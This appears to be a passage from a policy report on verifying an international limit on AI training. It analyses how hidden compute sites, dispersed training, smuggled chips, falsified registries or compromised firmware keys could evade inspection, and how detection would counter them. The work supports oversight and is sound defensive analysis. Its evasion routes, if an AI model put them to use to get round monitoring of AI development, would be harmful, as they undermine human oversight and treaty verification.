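Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point at which detection fails could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these results, don't say how many larger sites the sample included. They acknowledge that more effort might detect smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public research shows.

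Searches by people have also concentrated on large sites. Epoch AI finds data centres through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, then uses permits and company documents to estimate their size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch AI had identified held about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. The search has these gaps even though it looks for companies' ordinary data centres, which are much easier to find than secret ones.

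Satellites can also miss a site while it is under construction. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* describes a project that covered much less land than most 40 MW data centres. Builders cleared the site in January 2026 and put up the first structures in June, but the early work fell below SynMax's detection threshold. The company found this work when it rechecked its archived images. An inspectorate could do the same if it kept old images, but it would need a reason to look at that location again.

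In their 2024 survey, Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because they show heat, and the heat from computing is hard to mask. Data centres may also stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, which could distinguish them from buildings heated or cooled only during working hours. The satellite company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image that it says shows activity at a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. That site is one of the largest in the United States, so the image is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a small one.

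A satellite is also unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI or something else. Inspectors would therefore use images to list suspected sites and then visit them. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the list. Companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment could disclose their customers, and inspectors could compare the designs of declared data centres with the buildings to check for hidden rooms. The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear facilities in this way.

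### Data centres under water

A state might try to hide a site on the seabed, where no satellite could photograph it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) assesses whether this could work for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes the site would consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods and need 150 to 200 MW, including power for networking and other equipment.

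Nobody has built an underwater data centre close to the size of the one in the scenario. Microsoft ran one near Orkney from 2018 to 2020, but it used only 240 kilowatts, less than a six-hundredth of the power in the scenario. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial pods off Hainan, each with about 400 servers.

Teague and colleagues expect power and cooling to be manageable. Maintenance is the main obstacle. Unexpected failures interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. Microsoft's sealed underwater servers failed about an eighth as often as similar servers on land, but sealing doesn't prevent faults in the optical connections between machines, which technicians usually fix by hand.

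The best opportunities to detect such a site come during construction and maintenance:

| Activity | What inspectors could watch | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Making the pods | An assumed 20 to 30 shipyards able to build suitable pressure vessels | Satellites can reveal unusual production |
| Laying the power cable | About 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay a suitable cable | Ships broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot those that don't |
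| Repairing the equipment | Repeated visits by ships to the same place | The visits continue for as long as the site is in use |

Pods are harder to detect once they are running. Their heat would usually disperse before it measurably warmed the surface. Their transformers would emit a steady hum, but a sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, which often means inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so inspectors would need sonar images to confirm that the sound came from pods. A state could agree to host seabed sensors or regular surveys by underwater drones, and refusing would be a reason for suspicion.

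Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to hide computing, because a site on land would be easier to build and maintain. They still recommend that intelligence agencies follow the technology. Their conclusion is convincing for a site of the size they studied, where failures are constant and the cable must carry as much power as a small city uses. They did not study whether a site with a few hundred chips would be as impractical, although a state with so few chips would have little reason to put them under water.

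### Training spread across many sites

A state could also divide one training run among many small sites. In conventional training, chips exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In dispersed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites combine their results. This reduces traffic between sites enough to use ordinary internet connections, but makes training less efficient.

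Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that distributed training could be harder both to detect and to shut down. How large such runs can get is still uncertain. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the strictest proposed limit. Rahman's simulations, which extrapolate well beyond the experiments, suggest that much larger runs are feasible. Rahman concludes that inspectors could still detect such runs by combining a chip registry with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and conventional intelligence.

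The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) already prohibits unregistered dispersed training. Its cluster rule treats chips networked to work together as a single cluster, wherever they are. But inspectors who found one small group of chips might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network, and the group on its own could be legal.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how the institute changed the rule in response. The original version required registration only for clusters that exceeded the computing speed of 16 H100s. The new version also requires it for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

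Each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay below the speed limit and still train a large model. The memory limit would force a state to use smaller models or split each copy among several sites, both of which waste computing. MIRI estimates that the state would need five times as many sites. Each extra site requires more purchases and more electricity, and involves more people who might notice something.

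The limit should cause little trouble for legitimate users. Rahman notes that ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers fall well below it. Dispersed training is still possible under the limit, which works only if inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding at least some of the sites.

### Searching through the electricity grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that chance for the United States. Parshall starts with the smallest site that matters under MIRI's draft, a group of 16 H100s. The chips and their servers use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical American homes use.

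That is far too much for a household meter to hide, so inspectors could concentrate on businesses. Of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings, only about 943,000 use more than 25 kilowatts on average. A site with its own meter would also have an unusual pattern of use. Parshall measures this pattern with the load factor:

load factor = average power / peak power

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it uses less power at night, while a site that trains AI models around the clock would be close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six usually had a load factor above 0.9. A model representing 492,000 such buildings across the country had only about eight above that level. If the measured rate held nationally, inspectors would have to rule out about 3,700 ordinary buildings rather than about eight, which is still a manageable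 number.

Utilities have already found hidden users of about this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for parts of its network where the power going in didn't match the power recorded by customers' meters. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that the method works on real networks, although it relies on a mismatch that a site paying for its power would not create.

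### How many inspections a dispersed run would require

Electricity records are much less useful if the chips share a meter with a large business. For that case, Parshall calculates how many businesses inspectors would have to visit at random. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since the chips would noticeably increase a smaller business's power use. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to host 16 H100s.

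The model also assumes that the state has two years to finish its run. A longer run isn't worth starting, because a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. If *g* is the yearly growth rate of hardware performance, software efficiency or spending, the longest worthwhile run is:

T = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

Parshall follows Rahman in assuming that an agreement would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49, so *T* is about two years. At today's growth rates it would be about four and a half months.

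A run of 10^26 operations would then need about 130 host sites. The number of inspections follows from the same sampling formula that applies to plutonium containers. With 235,000 possible hosts and 131 actual ones, inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 sites over two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Parshall gives these yearly figures for runs of different sizes:

| Operations in the run | Host sites needed | Random inspections a year for a 95% chance |
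|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |

Smaller runs are harder to find because they involve fewer sites. The study does not cover the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, but the formula can be extended to it. A run of that size would need only two sites, so inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year, covering more than three-quarters of all possible hosts within two years. Random inspections are therefore a practical safeguard for a limit of 10^26 operations but unrealistic for 10^24.

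Finishing the run faster would not help the state much. If it used twice as many sites for half as long, inspectors would need roughly the same number of visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

MIRI's memory limit is most useful against large runs. If every site respected it, a run of 10^26 operations would need 298 hosts instead of 131, and the number of inspections would fall from 2,649 to 1,172 a year. For a run of 10^25, the number of hosts would rise only from 13 to 15.

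Parshall's main figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site. If they found them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. Under less favourable assumptions about which businesses act as hosts, the figure for 10^26 rises to about 6,700 visits a year. The study also assumes that each chip does about twice as much useful work per second as the earlier tables in this report assume. At the lower speed, the state would need about twice as many sites, and inspectors would need about half as many visits.

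Parshall compares the workload with that of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year. The comparison is fair for a government looking for a private company's chips in its own country, but less so for foreign inspectors. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Even the IAEA carried out just under 3,000 verifications worldwide in 2025.

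The electricity data raises the same problem. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government that ran a hidden site might also control the utility, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the grid or some way to check the utility's figures. Detailed meter readings also raise privacy concerns, though American law protects businesses less strictly than homes.

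### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal a site that has no unusual cooling or power use. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that states obey a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Eight of them target covert projects, and most of these would also help to find covert training. Scher ranks them informally by weighing their likely benefits against their costs:

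| Mechanism | What it could reveal | Precedent or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | A secret project that an insider knows about | A US financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 |
| Intelligence on known people and organisations | Suspicious hiring, chip rentals or communications | Arms control treaties already protect some national monitoring |
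| Intelligence to find unknown projects | Groups that nobody had suspected | AI research leaves fewer physical signs than weapons programmes |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Banned work, or contradictions between accounts | Chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff |
| International search warrants and inspections | Notes, files and computers | No state has yet used its right to short-notice chemical weapons inspections |
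| Public instructions from leaders | Little directly, but staff know that orders are no excuse | A CIA director ordered staff to report improper activities in 1973 |
| Lie detection | Answers that need further investigation | Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening |
| Sting operations | People willing to join a project or rent it chips | Police use them against drug dealing and terrorism |

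Whistleblower programmes come first on the list and require no new technology. Scher suggests secure anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for informants and their families. These programmes become more valuable as more people know about a project. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 20 people would have an 18% chance of exposure, and one with 300 would have a 95% chance.

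How many people a hidden project would need is uncertain. MIRI expects a dispersed run to involve tens of thousands of sites and considers it impossible to guarantee that none of the technicians would talk. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need only 130 to 300 sites. Each would need about one repair visit a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain 130 of them. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment, but the total could be hundreds of people instead of tens of thousands. A project at a single site would need fewer people.

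A government can also choose loyal staff, watch them closely and punish anyone who talks. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but much less effective against states. This is a serious weakness because states are also best able to falsify electricity data and refuse access to their airspace.

Interviews are meant to reach people who would not come forward on their own. Wasil and colleagues suggest holding them regularly, since an employer might otherwise prevent staff from contacting inspectors. Scher proposes that a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but it could discourage honest answers about a project run by that government.

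Inspectors would have to decide whom to interview and whose careers to follow. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people have relevant skills, although the number could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions. A list of tens of thousands is short enough for an inspectorate to notice if many leading researchers stopped publishing or moved to an employer with no obvious need for them. Inspectors could use such changes to decide which organisations to examine more closely, although the changes would not prove anything. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring researchers' employment, while five include whistleblower protections and six include satellites.

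National intelligence agencies are likely to do much of the work of finding hidden computing sites, as they did in most of the nuclear cases that Baker reviewed. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. An international inspectorate could use intelligence agencies' findings, but it would need a way to check them before accusing a state.

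Tracking people will become less effective if AI systems do more of the research, because a covert project would need fewer human experts. Inspectors would have fewer people to interview, and fewer people might report the project. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors could monitor those systems more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and ethical objections, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

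## Steps and safeguards that many routes share

A list of routes shows inspectors which steps several routes have in common. Four of the six routes end at a hidden site, for example, so a search for hidden sites covers all four. Safeguards can also share components, but a list of routes doesn't show which ones do. If inspectors use one chip registry both to recount chips and to check their locations, a false entry can defeat both checks.

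### The fewest steps that cover every route

A cut set is a set of steps that every route must cross. If inspectors could reliably detect each step in the set, they would leave no route uncovered. The main steps in the six routes are:

| Step | Routes that include it |
|---|---|
| Operate a hidden site | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Run forbidden training on declared machines | 1 |
| Remove declared chips | 2 |
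| Leave chips out of the opening declaration | 3 |
| Buy or smuggle chips from abroad | 4 |
| Make chips in secret | 5 |
| Transfer weights | 6 |

Three of these steps form a cut set: running forbidden training on declared machines, operating a hidden site and transferring weights. A smaller set would not cover every route, because no two of routes 1, 2 and 6 share a step. This assumes that the recipient in route 6 can run the copied model on a few chips that the agreement allows, and so doesn't need a hidden site.

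A cut set needs at least as many steps as the largest group of routes no two of which share a step, and sometimes it needs more. For example, one route might have steps A and B, another B and C, and a third C and A. Any two of these routes share a step, but no single step is on all three, so inspectors need two. In a network like the Jülich group's, if analysts count every way through it as a path, a theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927 guarantees that the smallest cut set is exactly as large as the largest group of paths no two of which share a step.

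The answer also depends on which steps the analysts include, even if the state's options stay the same. Routes 1 to 5 all end in a training run, which requires people to prepare the data, write the code and restart the run when it fails. If analysts add "employ skilled staff" as a step on those five routes, then employing skilled staff and transferring weights are enough to cover every route. One step is still too few, because a state can copy a finished model without having people who can train one.

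Adding a route can enlarge the cut set. A state that rented computing in a country outside the agreement would need neither declared machines nor a hidden site. The original three steps would not cover this route unless analysts counted bringing the model home as a transfer of weights. The two-step set would still cover it, because the state would also need people to run the training in a rented data centre.

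Counting the routes each step covers, as the IAEA does when it sets priorities, would put skilled staff first. Large numbers of people work on leading models. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers had publicly listed:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

But employing AI researchers is legal, so inspectors would have to tell a covert team apart from thousands of ordinary ones. A run just above the strictest limit would probably also need far fewer people than these models did. If AI systems eventually did all the training staff's work, the step would disappear from the routes, and the smallest cut set would have three steps again.

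### Choosing between cut sets

A cut set with few steps isn't much use if inspectors can't detect one of them. Baker and colleagues, who divide verification into tasks, make a similar point. They say the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest task, because a state that wants to avoid detection will exploit that one. Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of forbidden runs on declared machines, 50% of weight transfers and 20% of hidden sites. The state would use a hidden site, so inspectors would have a 20% chance of detecting it, even if they raised the detection rate on declared machines to 99%.

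Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that finding hidden capacity is the task "that determines whether verification succeeds". But they don't recommend putting all research into it, because progress may be easier on the other tasks.

Inspectors could also stop routes 2 to 5 by watching the four ways of obtaining the chips instead of searching for the hidden site. The resulting cut set has six steps instead of three, but it could still be cheaper. If a reliable search for hidden sites cost $100 million a year and a reliable check on each source of chips cost $15 million, the four checks would cost $60 million. Planners should therefore look for the cheapest reliable cut set, which may not be the smallest.

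Inspectors could also both check chip imports and search for hidden sites. A state that smuggled in chips would then have to evade the import checks and keep its site hidden. The search adds less protection if the two checks are likely to fail together.

Cut sets also assume that the state doesn't combine routes, for example by splitting a forbidden run between declared machines and a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer for such cases, such as halving the threshold for each task. With a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors would look for 5 × 10^23 undeclared operations at declared sites and the same number at hidden ones. A run split in two could not reach the limit unless at least one part reached half the limit.

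### What the safeguards rely on

The IAEA (2014) diagram that matches technical objectives with safeguards doesn't show what each safeguard depends on. The agency chooses more than one safeguard per objective for reasons of flexibility and cost, so two safeguards for the same objective may still rely on the same thing.

Path analysis alone therefore does not reveal shared components. Analysts also have to list what each safeguard needs to work. For covert training, four components matter most.

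Inspectors use the opening declaration to decide where to install their equipment, and they check chips against the registry and the delivery records behind it. Some safeguards also rely on the chip itself. The chip's maker signs its firmware, the basic software that controls it, with a secret key, and the chip is supposed to run only firmware with that signature. Many safeguards work only if the host state lets inspectors in or gives them data.

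The table marks the routes each safeguard could help to detect and which of the four components it relies on:

| Safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work records signed by chips | ● | | | | | | Declaration, registry, keys and firmware, access |
| Re-running work and accounting for chip time | ● | | | | | | Declaration, registry, access |
| Network taps | ● | | | | | ● | Declaration, access |
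| Power sensors at declared sites | ● | | | | | | Declaration, access |
| Seals, cameras and recounts | | ● | | | | | Declaration, registry, access |
| Location checks | | ● | | ● | | | Registry, keys and firmware |
| Audits of chip sales | | | ● | ● | | | Registry |
| Tracking of chip-making equipment | | | | | ● | | None of the four |
| Inspections of chip plants | | | | | ● | | Access |
| Satellite images | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | None of the four |
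| Electricity records | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | Access |
| Visits to suspected sites | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | Access |
| Security around model weights | | | | | | ● | Keys and firmware, access |
| Whistleblower programmes | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | Access, in part |
| Interviews | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | Access |
| National intelligence | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | None of the four |

These marks are judgements, and a full analysis would cover more components, such as the inspectorate's own computers. Some dependencies are easy to overlook. Signed work records depend on visits unless the chips are tamper-proof, because Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would otherwise have to check a random sample of chips for tampering. Whistleblower programmes can operate without the state's help, but they work much better if inspectors meet staff regularly.

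Reading down the columns shows how many safeguards each route would lose if one component failed:

| Route | Safeguards in the table | Left if the state refuses access | Left if the registry is false | Left if keys or firmware are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden run on declared machines | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2. Declared chips moved | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3. Chips left out of the declaration | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
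| 4. Chips bought or smuggled | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5. Chips made in secret | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6. Weights stolen or transferred | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The counts give all safeguards equal weight, although some are better than others. They still show that more safeguards depend on access than on any other component. They also show that refusing access would leave only whistleblowers and intelligence to cover route 6.

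### Failures that inspectors would notice and failures they would not

Refusing access has the widest effect, but inspectors would know about it immediately. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, or presume that the state has something to hide. A government could do more damage by appearing to cooperate. Its officials might choose which staff to present for interview, supply the electricity data and escort inspectors around a chip plant, so three safeguards would rely on one government's honesty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement of the agreement.

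Inspectors might never notice a false initial declaration. If a state leaves out 20,000 chips, the safeguards at declared sites could all work perfectly and still fail to detect them. Location checks would not help either, because the chips aren't in the registry. An audit of chip sales could reveal the gap, but a single false delivery record could corrupt both the audit and the registry.

Compromised keys and firmware would also be hard to notice. Anyone with a chip maker's signing key could approve firmware that produced false work records, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it. An attacker might not need the key. Baker and colleagues cite the case of a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024 alone.

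Manufacturers can correct some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspectorate that discovered a hardware flaw might have to go years without the safeguards that relied on those chips.

### The arithmetic of a shared failure

Suppose three safeguards cover the same step and each misses a violation 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the product rule that Listner and colleagues use gives the chance that all three miss it:

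0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from one shared failure, such as a false registry, which has a 5% chance of occurring. When it occurs, all three safeguards miss the violation. When it doesn't, each still has to miss often enough to bring its total to 10%. If *q* is that remaining chance:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

The chance that all three miss is then:

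0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Each safeguard is as good as before, but the combination is 50 times more likely to fail. Adding more safeguards that rely on the same registry barely helps:

| Number of safeguards | All miss if independent | All miss with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Adding more safeguards can't reduce the chance that they all fail below 5%, the chance of the shared failure. Halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce the chance that three safeguards all fail to about 2.5%, so an inspectorate in this position should spend any additional money on the registry rather than on a fourth safeguard.

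Even the 5% figure understates the risk if the state knows about the failure. The figure averages over good and bad registries, but a government that has falsified the registry knows that all three safeguards will miss its violation. A state could also delay its covert training until it obtained a leaked signing key. If the key had a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be about 40%.

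Analysts can correct the graph and game model for this. They calculate a route's non-detection probability twice, once with the component working and once with it failed. Take route 2, with recounts and location checks both watching for the removal of chips. If the registry is correct, each misses the removal 10% of the time. The search for hidden sites doesn't use the registry and misses 60% of the time:

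| State of the registry | Calculation | Chance that inspectors miss the route |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.6% |
| False | 1 × 1 × 0.6 | 60% |
| Average, if there is a 5% chance that it is false | 0.95 × 0.006 + 0.05 × 0.6 | 3.6% |

Multiplying the safeguards' average miss rates, as if the misses were independent, would give only a 1.3% chance that all of them miss. To test whether a state would be deterred from taking the route, analysts should use 60%, because that is the chance of escaping detection that a state with a falsified registry would expect.

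### The beta-factor model from reactor safety

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. Reactors have several copies of important equipment, so that one pump can fail without causing an accident. But a design flaw or a maintenance error can disable all the copies at once. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) calls these common cause failures and defines them as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Most reactor risk studies completed shortly before then had found that these failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

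Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced the beta-factor model, a simple way to estimate the effect. It divides each component's failures into those that happen alone and those that affect every copy. Engineers call the shared fraction β, but it is written φ here because β already stands for the non-detection probability. If each of *n* components fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

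φQ + [(1 − φ)Q]ⁿ

For three safeguards that each miss 10% of violations, the result depends almost entirely on φ:

| Fraction of misses with a shared cause, φ | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% |

In its reactor guide, the IAEA suggests starting with a factor of 0.1 for groups of similar components, then studying a group in more detail if its shared failures turn out to matter. With this factor, the three safeguards are already about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if they failed independently.

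The guide treats 0.1 as presumably cautious for reactor equipment, but it may not be cautious for inspections. Equipment failures are accidental, but a state that wants to train a model secretly has a reason to look for the single failure that defeats the most safeguards. Reactor engineers can also pool records from many plants to estimate the factor. An AI inspectorate would start without such records, so it would do better to test a range of values than to rely on one.

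The simple model has another limitation, because it treats every shared failure as total. A compromised signing key would defeat signed work records and might help someone steal weights, but it would leave power sensors unaffected. The IAEA prefers the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often one, two or more components fail together:

αₖ = failure events involving exactly k components / all failure events

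If tests of three safeguards produced 100 failure events, and 90 affected one safeguard, seven affected two and three affected all three, the factors would be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) gives a much fuller procedure, but the IAEA considered it so laborious that its own guide offers shorter options. In European and Scandinavian comparisons, the choice of model mattered little if analysts used consistent data.

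The IAEA also advises engineers to model known dependencies directly and use these factors only for the rest. For covert training, analysts would model the registry, the keys and the other known components directly, then use a beta factor to cover shared failures that nobody had thought of.

Different kinds of equipment can share a weakness. In a study of the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, analysts found that steam could disable all three pumps in a backup water system, even though electric motors drove two of them and a turbine drove the third. The IAEA warns in particular about different components that contain identical parts. For example, one flaw could affect both a network tap and a camera seal if their makers had used the same encryption software.

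### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", and their definition of a layer partly supports this. Each layer groups safeguards that rely on similar assumptions, such as trust in the chips or in sensors outside them. If the chips prove untrustworthy, every safeguard in the layer that relies on them may fail, but the sensors should still work. Grouping safeguards this way is better than counting each one as a separate layer, because many safeguards that could fail together are then in the same layer.

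The layers still overlap in several ways that the same paper describes:

| Layers | What they may share | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features, network taps, analog sensors | Software, hardware and suppliers that inspectors must trust | One flaw or dishonest supplier affects several layers |
| Chip features and network taps | Encryption keys | Taps can't read the traffic if the operator withholds the key |
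| Chip features and re-running work | The same model of chip | A hidden function in the chip falsifies both the record and the re-run |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence | Staff who are willing or able to reveal something | Strict vetting and surveillance weaken all three |

Inspectors could reduce some of these overlaps by asking the operator to convert its code so that they can re-run it on a different type of chip. Simulating the original chip instead would be practical only for very small tests. One expert estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the chip.

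Chips that refuse to run forbidden work would help with hidden sites, because even an undeclared chip would be useless for covert training. But somebody first has to find the factories and any older chips without the feature. Baker and colleagues expect that search to depend mainly on people and satellite images, so they describe this safeguard as only partly redundant with the other layers.

The three layers that depend on people could overlap a lot. In the earlier estimate, a project with 300 people had a 95% chance of exposure if each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it. If there is a 50% chance that the government's security service has frightened everyone into silence, the chance of exposure falls to about 48%. Interviews might not help much, because the same people would be answering the questions. National intelligence would still be partly independent, since it can also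 intercept communications or break into computers.

But layers can also protect one another, which the beta-factor model leaves out. To falsify the chips' records, a state might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the hardware or a chip factory to alter a design. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a design change, because it requires testing and several approvals. If an attack on the chips involved 40 extra people, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it, it would add a 33% chance of exposure. A state might then decide that attacking the chips would make its covert project less safe.

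Koopmanschap and Barten claim, more narrowly, that combining independent methods of searching for hidden sites raises the chance of detection. This is correct, but their analysis suggests that several of the methods are not independent. Most of the methods become weaker as sites get smaller, and satellites and aircraft both rely on the same visible cooling equipment.

No component has to fail for these methods to miss a site together. Suppose half of all hidden sites are large and half are small, and that two methods each miss 10% of the large ones and 90% of the small ones. Each method misses 50% of sites on average, so multiplying the averages suggests that both would miss 25%. The real figure is higher:

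0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

Together, the two methods would miss 41% of the sites, and a state that chose a small site would have an 81% chance of escaping both. Analysts should therefore estimate detection separately for each size of site before they multiply the probabilities.

Adding layers improves security as long as each new layer can fail independently of the others. Neither paper measures how often that would be true, and much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Until inspectors have tested the six layers together, they are closer to a research programme than to protection a treaty could rely on.

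### Keeping shared failures apart

In the reactor guide, the IAEA describes two kinds of defence against common cause failures. Engineers can make the components harder to damage or reduce the similarities that let one cause affect them all. In the guide's example, a maintenance worker fails to seal a pump's control cabinet, which does no harm until steam leaks into the room. Better sealing would protect each pump. Using different maintenance staff for different pumps would make it less likely that all the cabinets would be left open, though it might not reduce the number of individual mistakes.

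Inspectors could treat shared components in the same way:

| Shared component | Make it harder to corrupt | Make safeguards less dependent on it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening declaration | Collect sales records before negotiations end | Search for hidden sites without using the list of declared ones |
| Chip registry | Record every change and who made it | Keep a separate copy of makers' delivery records |
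| Keys and firmware | Require several parties to approve new firmware | Use sensors from a supplier that doesn't make the chips |
| Access | Set deadlines for visits and penalties for refusal | Use satellites and national intelligence |

If operators installed new firmware on every chip on the same day, one flaw could defeat all the chip-based safeguards before anyone noticed. Updating a small group first would let inspectors compare its records with those of the other chips. The same reasoning applies to replacing seals or cameras.

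Separate systems have drawbacks, since two copies of a registry give spies two places to steal from, and different types of sensor need different spare parts and training. An inspectorate couldn't separate everything, so it would have to start with the components whose unnoticed failure would defeat the most safeguards. For most of the routes here, that means checking the opening declaration and the registry before buying more equipment for declared data centres.
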